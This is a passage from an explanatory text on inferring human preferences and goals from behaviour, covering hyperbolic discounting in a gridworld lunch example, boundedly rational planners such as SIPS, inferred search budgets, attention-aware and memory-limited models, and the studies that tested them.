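Hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward delayed by d by 1/(1 + kd), produces this reversal. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31, or 3.23, and $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32, or 3.44, so the person prefers to wait. On day 30, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 110/2, or 55, so the person takes the $100. The extra day of waiting reduces the weight by 3% when it is a month away, but by half when the $100 is available immediately.

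An exponential discounter multiplies the weight by the same factor for every day of delay. With a daily factor of 0.95, the two sums are worth $21.46 and $22.43 a month in advance, and $100 and $104.50 on day 30. The larger sum is worth 4.5% more both times, so the person never switches. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* cites a 1955 proof by Strotz that any smooth discount curve other than an exponential leads to reversals. The hyperbola is therefore a convenient choice, and other smooth, non-exponential curves would also produce reversals.

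Discounters also differ in what they expect their later selves to prefer. A naive agent assumes that they will share its current preferences, while a sophisticated agent correctly predicts that they won't. On day 0, a sophisticated person would pay a small fee to lock in the $110, knowing that they would otherwise take the $100. A naive person sees no need to pay and ends up with the $100.

### Two routes to lunch

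The map below follows the version in the online book. S is the start, dots are streets, and x marks buildings. DS and DN are Donut South and Donut North, two branches of the same chain, N is the Noodle Shop, and V is the Vegetarian Cafe.

```
x   x   x   x   V   x
x   x   x   .   .   .
x   x   DN  .   x   .
x   x   x   .   x   .
x   x   x   .   .   .
x   x   x   .   x   N
.   .   .   S   x   x
DS  x   x   .   x   x
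```

Donut South is four steps from the start, Donut North and the Noodle Shop are five, and the cafe is seven. Each restaurant gives an immediate reward on arrival (how good the food tastes) and a delayed reward one step later (how the person feels after eating it). Separating these rewards lets the model represent food that is tempting because it tastes good right away.

Alice walks north on the shortest route to the cafe, turns left when she reaches Donut North, and eats there. This is a poor route whatever she wants. If she wanted a donut, Donut South was closer, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking. Beth sets off in the same direction but turns right at the first junction and takes the parallel street to the cafe. Her walk takes nine steps instead of seven, but it doesn't pass Donut North.

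Alice and Beth can have identical rewards and identical discounting. Alice is naive and Beth is sophisticated.

### The arithmetic of giving in

For example, let k = 1, and suppose a donut is worth 8 on arrival and a cafe meal is worth 20 one step after arrival. Donut North is right on the street, five steps from the start, and the cafe is three steps beyond it, which keeps the fractions simple. This table shows what each meal is worth to Alice as she walks.

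| Steps from Donut North | Donut there | Cafe meal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (the start) | 8/6 = 1.33 | 20/10 = 2.00 |
| 4 | 8/5 = 1.60 | 20/9 = 2.22 |
| 3 | 8/4 = 2.00 | 20/8 = 2.50 |
| 2 | 8/3 = 2.67 | 20/7 = 2.86 |
| 1 | 8/2 = 4.00 | 20/6 = 3.33 |
| 0 | 8.00 | 20/5 = 4.00 |

At the start, Alice values the cafe more than either Donut North or Donut South (Donut South is worth 8/5 = 1.60), so she heads for the cafe. Her preference reverses in the last two steps before Donut North, and at its door she values a donut twice as much as the cafe meal.

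Beth does the same sums at the start but also predicts what she will do at the door. The direct road would lead her to a donut, so it is worth 1.33. The detour adds two steps and lowers the cafe meal's value to 20/12, or 1.67, which still beats both Donut North and Donut South. If the detour were one step longer, the meal would be worth 20/13, or 1.54, and she would settle for Donut South. If a cafe meal were worth more than 40, it would beat the donut even at the door, and Beth would foresee that and walk straight past.

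Noise affects choices more when the options are far away, because discounting shrinks the differences between them. With β = 1, a softmax chooser would pick the cafe over Donut South only 60% of the time at the start, but would pick the donut 98% of the time at the door. So Alice reliably sets out for the cafe only if β is fairly large.

In the model, the undiscounted numbers, 20 and 8, represent what Alice and Beth want, which favours the self who sees both meals from far away. Beth's detour gives this some support, because she is willing to walk further to keep her later self from the donut. But the later self might object. According to the online book, the self at the start does better if the agent is sophisticated, while the later selves do better if it is naive.

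### One number separates Alice from Beth

The general model has two equations, one for choices and one for expected reward:

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β × ER(s, a, d))

ER(s, a, d) = r(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[ER(s′, a′, d + 1)]

In these equations, s is the walker's position, a is a move, and r(s, a) is the reward for making that move there. The delay d is how many steps ahead the walker is imagining. The second equation adds the move's discounted reward to the expected reward of everything after it. The next position is s′, and a′ is the move the walker expects to make there. E is an average over the possible positions and moves.

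To work out a′, the walker applies the first equation to an imagined future self, and has to give that self a delay:

- Naive: a′ is drawn from P(a′ | s′, d + 1)
- Sophisticated: a′ is drawn from P(a′ | s′, 0)

The rest of the model is the same for both. At the start, Alice imagines herself at the door of Donut North with a delay of 5, so the imagined Alice compares 8/6 with 20/10 and walks on. Beth imagines herself at the same door with a delay of 0, so the imagined Beth compares 8 with 20/5 and goes in. When Beth chooses at the start, she still weights that donut by 1/6, because it is five steps away. When either of them actually takes a step, the delay d is 0. If k is 0, the delay makes no difference and both agents become the ordinary softmax planner.

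In WebPPL the two equations become two functions that call each other. In outline:

```
function choose(place, delay):
    return Infer:
        move = any move available at place, at random
        factor(beta * value(place, move, delay))
        return move

function value(place, move, delay):
    if the walk is over: return 0
    now = reward(place, move) / (1 + k * delay)
    later = average of:
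        next = the place that move leads to
        next_move = sample from choose(next, delay + 1)
        value(next, next_move, delay + 1)
    return now + later
```

To choose a move, the program must compute the move's value, which depends on later moves. So `value` calls `choose` for the next position, which calls `value` again, and so on until the walker has eaten. The results then pass back up the chain to the first step. This program models Alice. Changing `choose(next, delay + 1)` to `choose(next, 0)` is the only edit needed to model Beth.

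Running the recursion literally would be very slow, because an 11-step walk with three moves available at each step has 177,147 possible sequences. But many sequences pass through the same position at the same step, so WebPPL can store each result and reuse it. The running time then grows only polynomially with the number of positions and steps.

A further extension allows the walker to be wrong about the town. The walker assigns a probability to each possible state, such as the Noodle Shop being open or closed, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule when it sees the shop. Its expected reward becomes an average over those states.

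### Working backwards from a route

Let θ stand for one setting of everything the observer has to infer: the rewards, the walker's initial beliefs, the type of agent (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), k and β. Then

P(θ | route) ∝ P(θ) × the product, over the steps taken, of P(step | position, delay 0, θ)

The delay is always 0 here because the walker took every observed step in the present. Other delays appear only inside the walker's imagination.

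Evans and colleagues give each component an independent uniform prior over a bounded interval and enumerate the combinations on a grid. With ten values each for two rewards, one belief, k and β, and with the three types, the grid would contain 300,000 possible walkers. The program computes how likely each walker was to take the observed route.

If the observer assumes that Alice knows the town, the two main explanations for her route are that she is naive or that she is very noisy. If she is naive, the cafe meal must be worth more to her than the donut, or she would not have set out for it, but not so much more that she would have walked past the donut shop. In the example above with k = 1, the meal has to be worth between two and five times as much as the donut. The posterior over the two rewards is therefore a band that limits their ratio but leaves the size of each open.

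The band is narrow enough to weaken the case for temptation. If the two rewards are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, 15% of the pairs fall inside it, so a noiseless naive walker whose rewards we don't know would take Alice's route about 15% of the time. Someone who picked a way forward at random at each junction, and never turned back, would take it one time in twelve, or about 8%. A single lunch therefore favours temptation over random walking by less than two to one. More lunches of the same kind would help distinguish them, because a naive walker with the right rewards repeats the mistake and a random one usually doesn't.

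Beth's route links the cafe's reward to the strength of her discounting, k. With a donut worth 8 and a cafe meal worth 20, she takes the detour if k is between 0.375 and 1.5. Below that range the donut doesn't tempt her, so she has no reason to take the detour. Above it she is too impatient for a long walk and goes to Donut South. If the meal is worth 30, k has to be at least 0.69, because only stronger discounting would make her give up a better meal for the donut. If the meal is worth only 12, she doesn't take the detour at any value of k. The posterior in the paper has the same general shape. A low reward for the cafe fits her route badly whatever k is, and a high reward fits only if k is also high.

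The detour also passes right beside the Noodle Shop. If the shop is closed, Beth may have gone there for noodles, found it closed, and carried on to the cafe. This explanation requires both that she believed the shop was open and that she strongly likes noodles. The route is good evidence that she likes noodles a lot if she was sure the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed. An observer who assumes that Beth is well informed never considers this explanation.

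### Two donuts and one salad

The observer's assumptions matter most when someone more often chooses the thing they want less. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a walker eats at the Donut Store on the first and third of three occasions and takes Beth's detour to the cafe on the second. An observer who only counted meals and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the counts would conclude that the walker prefers donuts, with a best-fitting reward difference of (ln 2)/β.

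Their model instead gives a probability of 0.59 (plus or minus 0.05) that the walker prefers the cafe, because of the detour. The detour would be a long mistake for a walker who likes donuts best. It makes sense if the walker likes the cafe best but is prone to temptation, which can also explain the donuts.

At 0.59 the odds are only about 1.4 to 1, so this is a weak conclusion. It also depends on the prior, since a lower prior probability of very noisy walkers makes the detour less likely to be an accident and raises the posterior above 0.59.

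An observer whose model leaves out time inconsistency attributes the second walk to noise, so their forecasts of future meals are close to guesses. An observer whose model includes temptation can predict that the walker will eat donuts when the only road passes the shop and eat at the cafe when there is a way around it.

### Asking other people

Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with people's judgments because Alice is fictional and they could not check her real preferences. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, reports that the team recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and treated their judgments as a "gold standard" for simple everyday situations because preference-learning algorithms were so primitive.

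In the first experiment, one group saw Alice's route and another saw Beth's, with 120 people in total. They knew that the walker was well informed, and had seen two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. They then rated the plausibility of four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. The researchers had taken these explanations from a pilot study in which people wrote their own. Giving in to temptation got the highest ratings for Alice, and avoiding temptation got the highest for Beth. The alternatives included wanting a change, wanting a long walk, and simply liking donuts.

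This is the best evidence that onlookers see temptation in the routes, but the set-up encouraged them to. They knew from the earlier trips what the walker liked, and the instructions had ruled out ignorance on the walker's part, so they had few other ways to explain an odd route.

In the second experiment, people saw one route with no background and explained it in their own words. They were free to suppose that the walker was mistaken about the town. Thirty-one people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories and matched each category to settings of the model. For example, they matched "He did not know there was a closer location" to walkers who gave Donut South less than a 0.15 probability of being open. Another category was a preference for one donut branch over the other, which the model allowed in this experiment. The model's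 score for each category was the average probability it gave the route across all walkers who fitted the description.

The three highest-scoring explanations for each route were the same for people and the model. Temptation ranked below false beliefs and ordinary preferences in both. In the model, this is because temptation explains the route only if the rewards fall within the narrow band described above, so most naive walkers would have gone somewhere else. Some people suggested temptation unprompted, and one wrote of Alice's donut that "the temptation was too much to fight".

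In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches and judged which restaurant the walker preferred. The cafe was chosen by 54%, compared with the model's 59%. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but it was 27 people out of 50. The paper gives a margin of 7 percentage points, which is one standard error for a sample of that size. A 95% interval runs from about 40% to 68%, so the result doesn't show that people lean towards the cafe. It does count against the idea that people assume someone most values whatever they choose most often, because if nearly everyone had assumed that, a clear majority would have said donuts.

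The two percentages also measure different things, since the 59% is a degree of confidence and the 54% is a share of people. If fifty people each thought the cafe 59% likely and gave the likelier answer, all fifty would say the cafe. A split of 54 to 46 matches the model only if people answer in proportion to their confidence, or if they start from different assumptions that happen to average out close to the model's figure.

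### How far to trust the onlookers

The experiments suggest that people explain odd routes by temptation and ignorance as well as by taste, and that a model with all three can reproduce much of what they say. Such a model is useful for a system that has to make sense of people roughly as other people do.

But onlookers and the model can agree and both be wrong. This is a particular concern here because a donut chain and a vegetarian cafe are close to a stock example of temptation and virtue, so the names alone may have suggested the story. Rerunning the experiment with shops called A and B, or with the names swapped, would show how much people inferred from the route. If they no longer explained the route by temptation, the model would have matched a common belief about donuts rather than people's skill at reading behaviour.

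It is also unclear how well the method would work outside this town. The map has four restaurants and a few junctions, and the researchers chose the priors and the possible biases themselves. They designed the task so that these biases were enough to explain the routes. A real person's odd route might have a cause that isn't on the list, such as seeing a friend in the window of Donut North, and the model would then divide its probability among false explanations. Evans and colleagues name more realistic domains and alternatives to human judgment as priorities for later work.

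A stronger test would use independent evidence of what people want. Researchers could ask people in advance where they hope to eat, record where they go, and check whether the model can infer the plan from the route. This would still assume that people's earlier plans, rather than their later choices, show what they want, so the result would only matter to someone who accepts that assumption.

### A promise to a friend

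*Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, a 2015 workshop paper by Evans and colleagues, applies the same planner to procrastination. (The paper also covers planners that look only a few steps ahead or sample a few outcomes.) A friend has a paper due in eight days and wants comments on it. You can promise to help or do nothing. After promising, you can do the work on any later day. Doing it lowers your utility by 1, once, and earns you a reward R every day from the next day until the deadline. Each day you leave the promise unfulfilled lowers your utility by a tiny amount.

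A rational person who promises on the first day and works on the second collects R six times. If we ignore the tiny cost, this is worth doing when R is more than 1/6. Otherwise, the person should never promise.

Now suppose the person is a naive discounter with k = 1 and R = 0.6. Putting the work off from today until tomorrow cuts the discounted effort from 1 to 1/2, a saving of 0.50, and loses one day's reward, worth 0.6/2 = 0.30, so the person prefers to wait. Putting it off from tomorrow until the day after saves only 1/2 − 1/3, or 0.17, and loses 0.6/3 = 0.20, so the person plans to start tomorrow. The person promises to do the work, intending to start then, but makes the same calculation the next day and puts it off again. After a few days, too little time is left for the work to seem worth doing.

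If k is at least 1 and we again ignore the tiny cost, a naive discounter promises at once but never does the work whenever R is between k/(1 + k) and k. The upper limit grows with k, so someone can care a great deal about helping and still never help. An observer who assumes the person plans well would infer from the inaction that R is small. Kumar reports that the workshop paper shows such mistakes can be arbitrarily bad.

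Evans and colleagues compare two observers who see a person promise on the first day and then do nothing for the remaining seven. Both conclude that R is probably low. The observer who allows for discounting gives a higher estimate, because steep discounting can explain some of the idleness. The observer who assumes optimal planning must also conclude that the person is very noisy, since a careful planner would not go to the trouble of making a promise and then break it. In the online book's example, by contrast, the person finished the work at the last minute, which showed that they cared about it.

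The promise is the informative part of the record, like Fred's nicotine patches, because someone who didn't care about the friend would have had no reason to make it. But a sophisticated discounter with k = 1 and R = 0.6 wouldn't make it either. Even on the second day, with six rewards still to come, the work has a utility of −1 and the discounted rewards total only 0.96. She would foresee never doing the work, so she would decline. An observer couldn't distinguish her from someone who doesn't care, although she would gladly help if she didn't discount. Beth could reveal her preference by taking a second street, but this problem has no detour, so the observer learns less about someone who foresees her own behaviour.

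### Real discounters

Outside these small worlds it can be hard to tell whether someone is naive or sophisticated. The course notes *Predictably Misbehaving* describe a 2006 study by DellaVigna and Malmendier of three US health clubs, where customers could pay about $80 a month or $10 a visit. The 89% who chose the monthly contract went 4.8 times a month on average, so they paid about $17 a visit. A naive discounter would buy the contract because they expected to go far more often. A sophisticated one might buy it on purpose, because a visit is harder to skip when it costs nothing at the door.

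Members also went an average of 2.31 months without a visit before they cancelled. This delay fits the naive account more easily, because a naive member can plan every day to cancel tomorrow. Forgetting about the contract would produce much the same delay.

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested whether hyperbolic discounting comes from mistakes people make because delayed payments are hard to value. They found that the pattern was stronger in people who chose inconsistently or were unsure of their answers, and that making the task more complex strengthened it. Nearly the same pattern appeared in problems that needed similar calculations but involved no delay.

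Even a perfectly patient person can appear to discount hyperbolically. Suppose Alice judges a future meal by imagining it, and the variance of her error is c × d, where d is the delay. It makes sense for her to rely less on noisier estimates and more on what meals are usually worth to her. If v is the variance in what meals are worth to her, Bayes' rule gives her estimate a weight of v/(v + cd), which equals the hyperbolic discount factor 1/(1 + kd) with k = c/v.

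If this account is right, Evans and colleagues are right to put the curve in the planner rather than the reward. But k would then measure how hard a decision is to think about, so a value estimated from questions about money might poorly predict how someone behaves outside a donut shop. The evidence in *Complexity and Time* concerns financial rewards, and the smell of fresh donuts may affect people differently.

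A person's k may also vary. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, measured the same people repeatedly and found systematic variation in how each of them discounted. The walker may have had the same tastes at all three lunches but been more patient on the second day. An observer could allow for this by letting k change between trips, but could then infer even less from three lunches about which restaurant the walker prefers.

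## People who plan with limited search, attention or memory

Alice ate a donut because her preference reversed on the way to the cafe. Someone who never discounts could also end up with a donut by not thinking far enough ahead. Suppose a walker in Alice's town considers only the places they can reach in four steps and gives everything further away a value of zero. They get a reward of 20 for a cafe meal and 8 for a donut, counted on arrival. At the usual start, Donut South is the only restaurant within four steps, so they go there. If they start three steps further north, the cafe is four steps away, so they walk past Donut North and eat at the cafe. Their choice changes with the starting point even though their rewards stay the same.

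Kumar reports that the 2015 workshop paper by Evans and colleagues included two "greedy" or "myopic" planners, which look only a short way ahead. Another planner in that paper uses Monte Carlo simulation, imagining a few random outcomes of each option and comparing the averages. Suppose a short cut saves a minute 19 times in 20 and otherwise takes an hour longer, so on average it loses about two minutes. A person who imagines five trips has a 77% chance of imagining no delay and so taking the short cut. Someone who imagines a hundred trips will take it only 4% of the time. A softmax observer who saw someone take the short cut most days would conclude that the person didn't much mind losing an hour.

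These mistakes depend on how hard a problem is to think through, whereas softmax errors depend only on how much the options differ in value. But a fixed horizon is too crude for many problems. If the walker looks only three steps ahead, no restaurant is in range of the start, so they have no reason to choose one direction over another. Real people in that position have a rough idea of which direction is promising.

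### Search a little, then act

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) based their planner on this rough idea in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. The planner's goal is a reward function that rewards one outcome, such as picking up a blue gem.

1. If the person's current plan covers the situation they are in, they take the next action in the plan without further thought.
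2. If the plan has run out, or something unexpected has happened, they draw a search budget at random. This is the number of situations they will explore in their head before acting. The distribution (a negative binomial) makes very short and very long searches unlikely, and its average is 38 at the settings used in the main tests.
3. For each situation s they could explore next, they estimate the total cost f(s) = c(s) + h(s), where c(s) is the cost of getting there and h(s) is a rough guess at the remaining distance to the goal. They pick one with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ).
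4. When they reach the goal or use up the budget, they adopt the path to the last situation they picked, even if it stops well short of the goal.

Steps 3 and 4 are a noisy version of A\*, a standard search algorithm that always explores the situation with the lowest f. Step 3 uses the softmax formula again, with 1/γ in place of β, but here it controls what the person thinks about. Once they have a plan, they follow it exactly.

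In Doors, Keys & Gems, one of the test games, a player walks through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one example, a player who wants the blue gem uses a key on the first door in its direction without first collecting two more keys they need, so they can no longer get the gem.

An observer who assumes full planning has to treat this move as an accident or a sign of some other goal, because a full planner who wanted the blue gem would see that opening the door puts it out of reach. A player with a small planning budget could want the blue gem and still open the door. The squares behind the door are close to the gem, so the player considers them first and may stop before discovering what else the route requires.

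Suppose 40% of players who want the blue gem would make this mistake, while 2% of players who want the red gem would open the door by accident. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, opening the door raises the probability of blue to 95%. If the observer instead thinks that blue-gem players would also open it 2% of the time, the move provides no evidence about the goal. An observer can therefore learn from a failed attempt only if its model of the player allows for that kind of failure.

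### Keeping track of many guesses

Many combinations of a goal and a series of partial plans could lie behind the player's moves, far too many for the observer to list. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore use a particle filter, which keeps a limited number of weighted guesses and updates them as the player moves. They call the method Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS).

1. The observer starts with a set of guesses, each with a goal drawn from the prior and a weight of 1.
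2. Each time the player moves, the observer runs the planner forward one step for every guess. This takes new searching only when a guess's plan has run out.
3. The observer multiplies each guess's weight by the probability of what they just saw, given where the simulated player is. A small allowance for errors of observation stops a near miss from dropping to zero.
4. If a few guesses come to hold most of the weight, the observer copies them and discards weak ones. The observer can then try changing some guesses, for instance by switching the goal or replanning from the point where the simulated route left the real one.
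5. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by guesses with that goal.

Most ways of inferring goals require the observer to work out in advance how to reach every possible goal from every starting point. SIPS avoids this because it assumes the player hasn't worked it out either.

### How well SIPS finds the goal

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS on four problems: the gem game, a taxi carrying a passenger, a player stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and a hacker carrying out one of 20 sets of attacks on up to ten servers. They compared SIPS with two softmax observers. One computed the value of actions by sampling situations at random. The other was given the test routes in advance, so it could concentrate on the situations that came up in them. That isn't possible in practice, but it makes a useful benchmark. The table shows how often each method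 ranked the true goal first after half of the route.

| Problem | Goals | Possible situations | SIPS | Softmax | Softmax with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 56% | 42% | 44% |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 74% | 33% | 60% |
| Block Words | 5 | about 10⁵ | 84% | 49% | 80% |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary softmax observer does no better than guessing on the gems and hacker problems. Its calculations hadn't converged, so these scores reflect the limits of its computation more than whether people are noisy or short-sighted. The observer with advance knowledge is a better test of the planner itself. Compared with that observer, SIPS is mainly better at guessing early. It leads on three of the four problems at the halfway point but trails on all four by the three-quarter point.

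SIPS also had an advantage in these tests, because its own planner had generated the imperfect routes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore tested it on routes from five people. Three quarters of the way through a route, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem task and 73% in the word task, compared with 73% and 87% for simulated players that matched its assumptions. It was right only 43% of the time for simulated word-builders that used a cruder estimate of how close they were to finishing.

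Unlike the lunch experiments, these tests have a right answer, because each simulated player had a known goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also compared SIPS with human onlookers, in a pilot study with eight people and ten routes, six of them flawed or failed. The correlation with people's average judgments was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the softmax observer with advance knowledge. On one route, the player picks up a key, sets off, then goes back for a second key, needed only for the blue gem. When the player turned back, people and SIPS both switched from predicting the yellow gem to predicting the blue one. The softmax observer stayed with yellow, because its model assumes a noisy walker, who might easily undo a few steps by accident.

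### Slips, bad plans and misspelled goals

A SIPS player can plan badly but always carries out the planned action. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two kinds of mistake. The player may take a random action instead of the planned one, and may temporarily confuse the goal with a similar one. For example, someone stacking blocks to spell "pear" might aim for "paer" for a while before noticing.

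How long a mistake lasts helps to identify its cause. For example, a person who forgets their keys and turns back one step out of the house has probably made a slip. If they get to the bus stop before turning back, they probably planned badly.

Alanqary and colleagues showed people 16 routes in the gem game and up to 10 of 16 in the word game, pausing to ask which goal was most likely. The model's correlation with the average human judgment was 0.87 for the gems (18 people) and 0.86 for the words (27 people). When a player used up a key and could no longer reach the red gem, both people and the model immediately identified red as the goal. The softmax observer instead lowered its probability for red and raised it for yellow, the only gem still obtainable without a key. When a player spelled "paer", the softmax observer favoured "reap", which was fewer moves away than "pear".

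Simpler models matched people slightly better than the full model on gem routes that contained only slips, and on word routes with slips or bad plans. Most of the bad plans in the word game wasted only a move or two, so ordinary noise explained them well enough. The full model's added parts matter when a mistake is long or can't be undone.

The researchers also chose each model's settings to maximise its correlation with the same judgments. The best settings for the full model gave an average search budget of 18 situations in both games. This was the lowest average they tried, so people may assume that others consider even fewer.

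People could often judge the goal even when they couldn't describe the mistake. Participants noticed that something had gone wrong in 81% of the flawed gem routes and 70% of the flawed word routes that the researchers asked about. But in the word game, they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time.

### Inferring how long someone thinks

SIPS uses the search budget to explain a player's moves, but it doesn't estimate how much a particular person tends to think. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) focused on inferring this in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*.

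The first example is a walker in a maze, who goes to a blue star if it is the only one but prefers an orange star if both are there. In another maze, the orange star is no further away but the route to it is harder to find, and the walker goes to the blue one. No reward function makes all three routes optimal. Softmax choice doesn't explain them either, because it depends on the value of the best route to each star, which hasn't changed. A limit on how far the walker can search explains all three. A helper who knew the limit could also offer a useful hint, such as "turn right at the start".

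Jacob and colleagues give each person or group a probability distribution over budgets. The probability of an action is then an average:

P(action | reward) = Σₙ P(n) × P(action | reward, n)

where n is how many steps of computation the person does before acting. The observer fits the reward and the distribution over n together.

The observer needs the planner's answer for every possible n, but many planning methods can produce them all in a single run. These methods are anytime algorithms, which build up an answer step by step and can stop at any point. Running such a planner for 20 steps also produces its answers after 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 19 steps, whereas running it separately for each of the 20 budgets would take 210 steps.

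The first test used simulated walkers in mazes with five exits. The walkers searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The method predicted 44% of their moves exactly, compared with 20% for a softmax model and 16% for a model that assumed everyone searched 20 moves ahead. The method also inferred almost perfectly how far ahead each walker searched, while the softmax model fitted roughly the same noise parameter, β, to all five walkers.

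Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from mistakes about how much each exit was worth. Some must also have come from the walkers' randomness, since they chose by softmax among their estimates. But if the suggestion is even partly right, the method was better at learning how far the walkers could see than at learning what they wanted, and a helper needs to know both.

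The other two tests used human data. The first was a language game in which a speaker sees three colours and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. A speaker who would normally say "purple" may say "blue" if another of the colours is also purple. The budget is the number of steps of reasoning about how the listener will interpret the word. The data came from 948 games with about 47,000 rounds, and the models had to infer which colour the speaker meant.

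| How the researchers grouped the games | Softmax | Inferred budget |
|---|---|---|
| By the players' skill | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| By difficulty | 83.5% | 82.7% |

A model with no reasoning about the listener scored 83.3%, so the budget adds almost nothing to the predictions. It makes them worse when the games are grouped by difficulty. Judging by the inferred budgets, the weakest players appeared to describe colours literally, while stronger players sometimes took the listener into account. When the researchers grouped games by difficulty, this reasoning about the listener appeared only in the hardest ones.

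The chess test used about 75,000 moves, with information about the players' ratings and time limits. Here the budget is the number of positions a player examines in a standard game-tree search. With players grouped by rating, the method correctly predicted 44.17% of moves. The best existing approach, which adjusts how far the search departs from the moves people usually play, predicted 43.77%, or one fewer in every 250 moves. A model with no search predicted 42.06%.

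The inferred budget was larger for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents and for games with more time per move. The method did not force this pattern, so the pattern is decent evidence that the budget measures something like thinking. But the researchers assumed that everyone was trying to win, and they learned and fixed the value of each position before estimating the budgets, so the chess test did not involve inferring what players wanted.

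### What a driver doesn't notice

A person can also plan badly because they leave things out. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, which appeared in October 2025, Banerjee and colleagues model a driver who attends to some of the objects on the road and plans perfectly as if the others didn't exist. At the start of a trip, the driver picks a set of objects C with probability

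P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + bias(C))

V(C) is how well the driver would actually do by attending only to the objects in C, and |C| is the number of those objects, so each one subtracts one point for effort. The bias term adds a number λ for each object of a given type, such as ice, cones or parked cars. A driver with a negative λ for ice tends to overlook it, as someone who learned to drive in southern California might.

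The observer infers the λs from the driver's movements. The method assumes that the observer already knows the reward. All the drivers are simulated.

In a small grid world, a driver earns 100 points for reaching the destination, loses 10 for hitting a cone, and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. The team simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and observed 125 trips by each. They recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but the bias about parked cars less well.

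The formula helps explain the difference. Suppose a driver has a bias of −20 against noticing both cones and parked cars, and could dodge either without losing points. Noticing a cone in the way saves 10 points, so the log-odds of noticing it are 10 − 1 − 20 = −11, and the driver nearly always hits it. Noticing a parked car saves the 100 points for the crash and the 100 for the destination, so the log-odds are 200 − 1 − 20 = 179. The driver always notices the car, as would a driver with no bias, so an observer can't measure the bias against noticing parked cars from what the driver does.

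The team also asked whether an ordinary reward model could imitate an inattentive driver. They simulated 100 trips by someone who tended to overlook ice, then fitted a model of a driver who noticed everything to those trips. They allowed the fitted driver softmax noise, some random moves, a different discount rate and an extra reward for driving on ice between cones. Even so, the original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted one crossed the first and mostly avoided the second. The fitted driver was also more erratic and sometimes never reached the destination. A strange enough reward can explain many mistakes, but none of the rewards the team tried reproduced this driver's behaviour.

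For a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues used ten traffic scenes from a public dataset recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo. A trained program drove one car while seeing only one other vehicle, and all the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. The biases now concerned how the vehicle it saw was moving, such as whether it was on a collision course. The method recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from 12 minutes of driving each, split into 80 nine-second trips. More data brought little improvement.

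This shows that the calculation works in realistic traffic, but not that people's attention works this way. The team names tests on human behaviour as the next step. Real drivers also look around during a trip, whereas the simulated drivers choose what to notice at the start and never reconsider.

### Forgetting what you saw

In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) model people who plan well but have poor memories. These people learn the truth and then forget it, whereas the walker who wrongly thought a shop was open had a false belief from the start.

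The test uses a T-shaped maze. A simulated player can look into a room at the bottom to see an object, then has to walk to whichever end of the T has a matching object. At each step, every stored sighting of the object has a probability θ of disappearing from memory. With θ = 0.4, a single sighting has a 13% chance of surviving four steps. With three sightings of the same age, the chance that at least one survives is 34%, so the player does better if it keeps looking before setting off.

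With perfect memory, the simulated players took one look and went straight to the right end. At θ = 0.4 they stayed to look longer, and at θ = 0.7 they sometimes forgot on the way and went back to check. At θ = 1 they guessed without looking. An observer who assumed perfect memory would find the trips back to the room pointless, and might conclude that the player liked being there.

The observer is given the maze and the player's goal, and infers θ and what the player currently remembers. It uses one set of particles for θ and, for each value of θ, another set for the possible contents of the player's memory. After 100 steps, the average error in θ was 0.0087 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, and the error had fallen by 90% after 45. In one run with a true θ of 0.4, the observer could not distinguish 0.4 from 0.6 for a while, because players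 with those two values often act the same way.

Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the player of what they had seen, or tell them where to go. It received a small penalty for each reminder and a larger one for each instruction. The assistant rarely interrupted players with θ up to 0.3. It gave many more reminders and instructions when θ was between 0.4 and 0.8, and mostly instructions when θ was 0.9 or higher, where a player would forget a reminder straight away.

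All of this is simulated, and the players learned their strategies by practising with the memory they had. In effect, they knew how forgetful they were, much as Beth foresees her own temptation. Real people may not know this about themselves. A forgetful person who trusts their memory would take one quick look and leave, just like someone with perfect memory, so this observer would at first overestimate that person's memory.

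### Following a script

The planners so far all have goals, but people do many things by routine. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, point out that we can predict what someone at a crossing will do without knowing where they are going. Their method, ROTE, uses a language model to write short Python programs that could have produced the actions seen so far, then weights the programs by Bayes' rule.

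The prior favours short programs. To compute the likelihood, ROTE gives the action a program predicts at each step probability 1 − ε and splits ε equally among the other actions. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, the observed action has probability 0.9 if the program predicted it and 0.02 if it didn't. Over 20 steps, a program with 19 correct predictions therefore has a likelihood about four million times that of one with 15, so the less accurate program would have to be far shorter to be preferred. To predict the next action, ROTE runs the most probable programs and takes a weighted average of their predictions.

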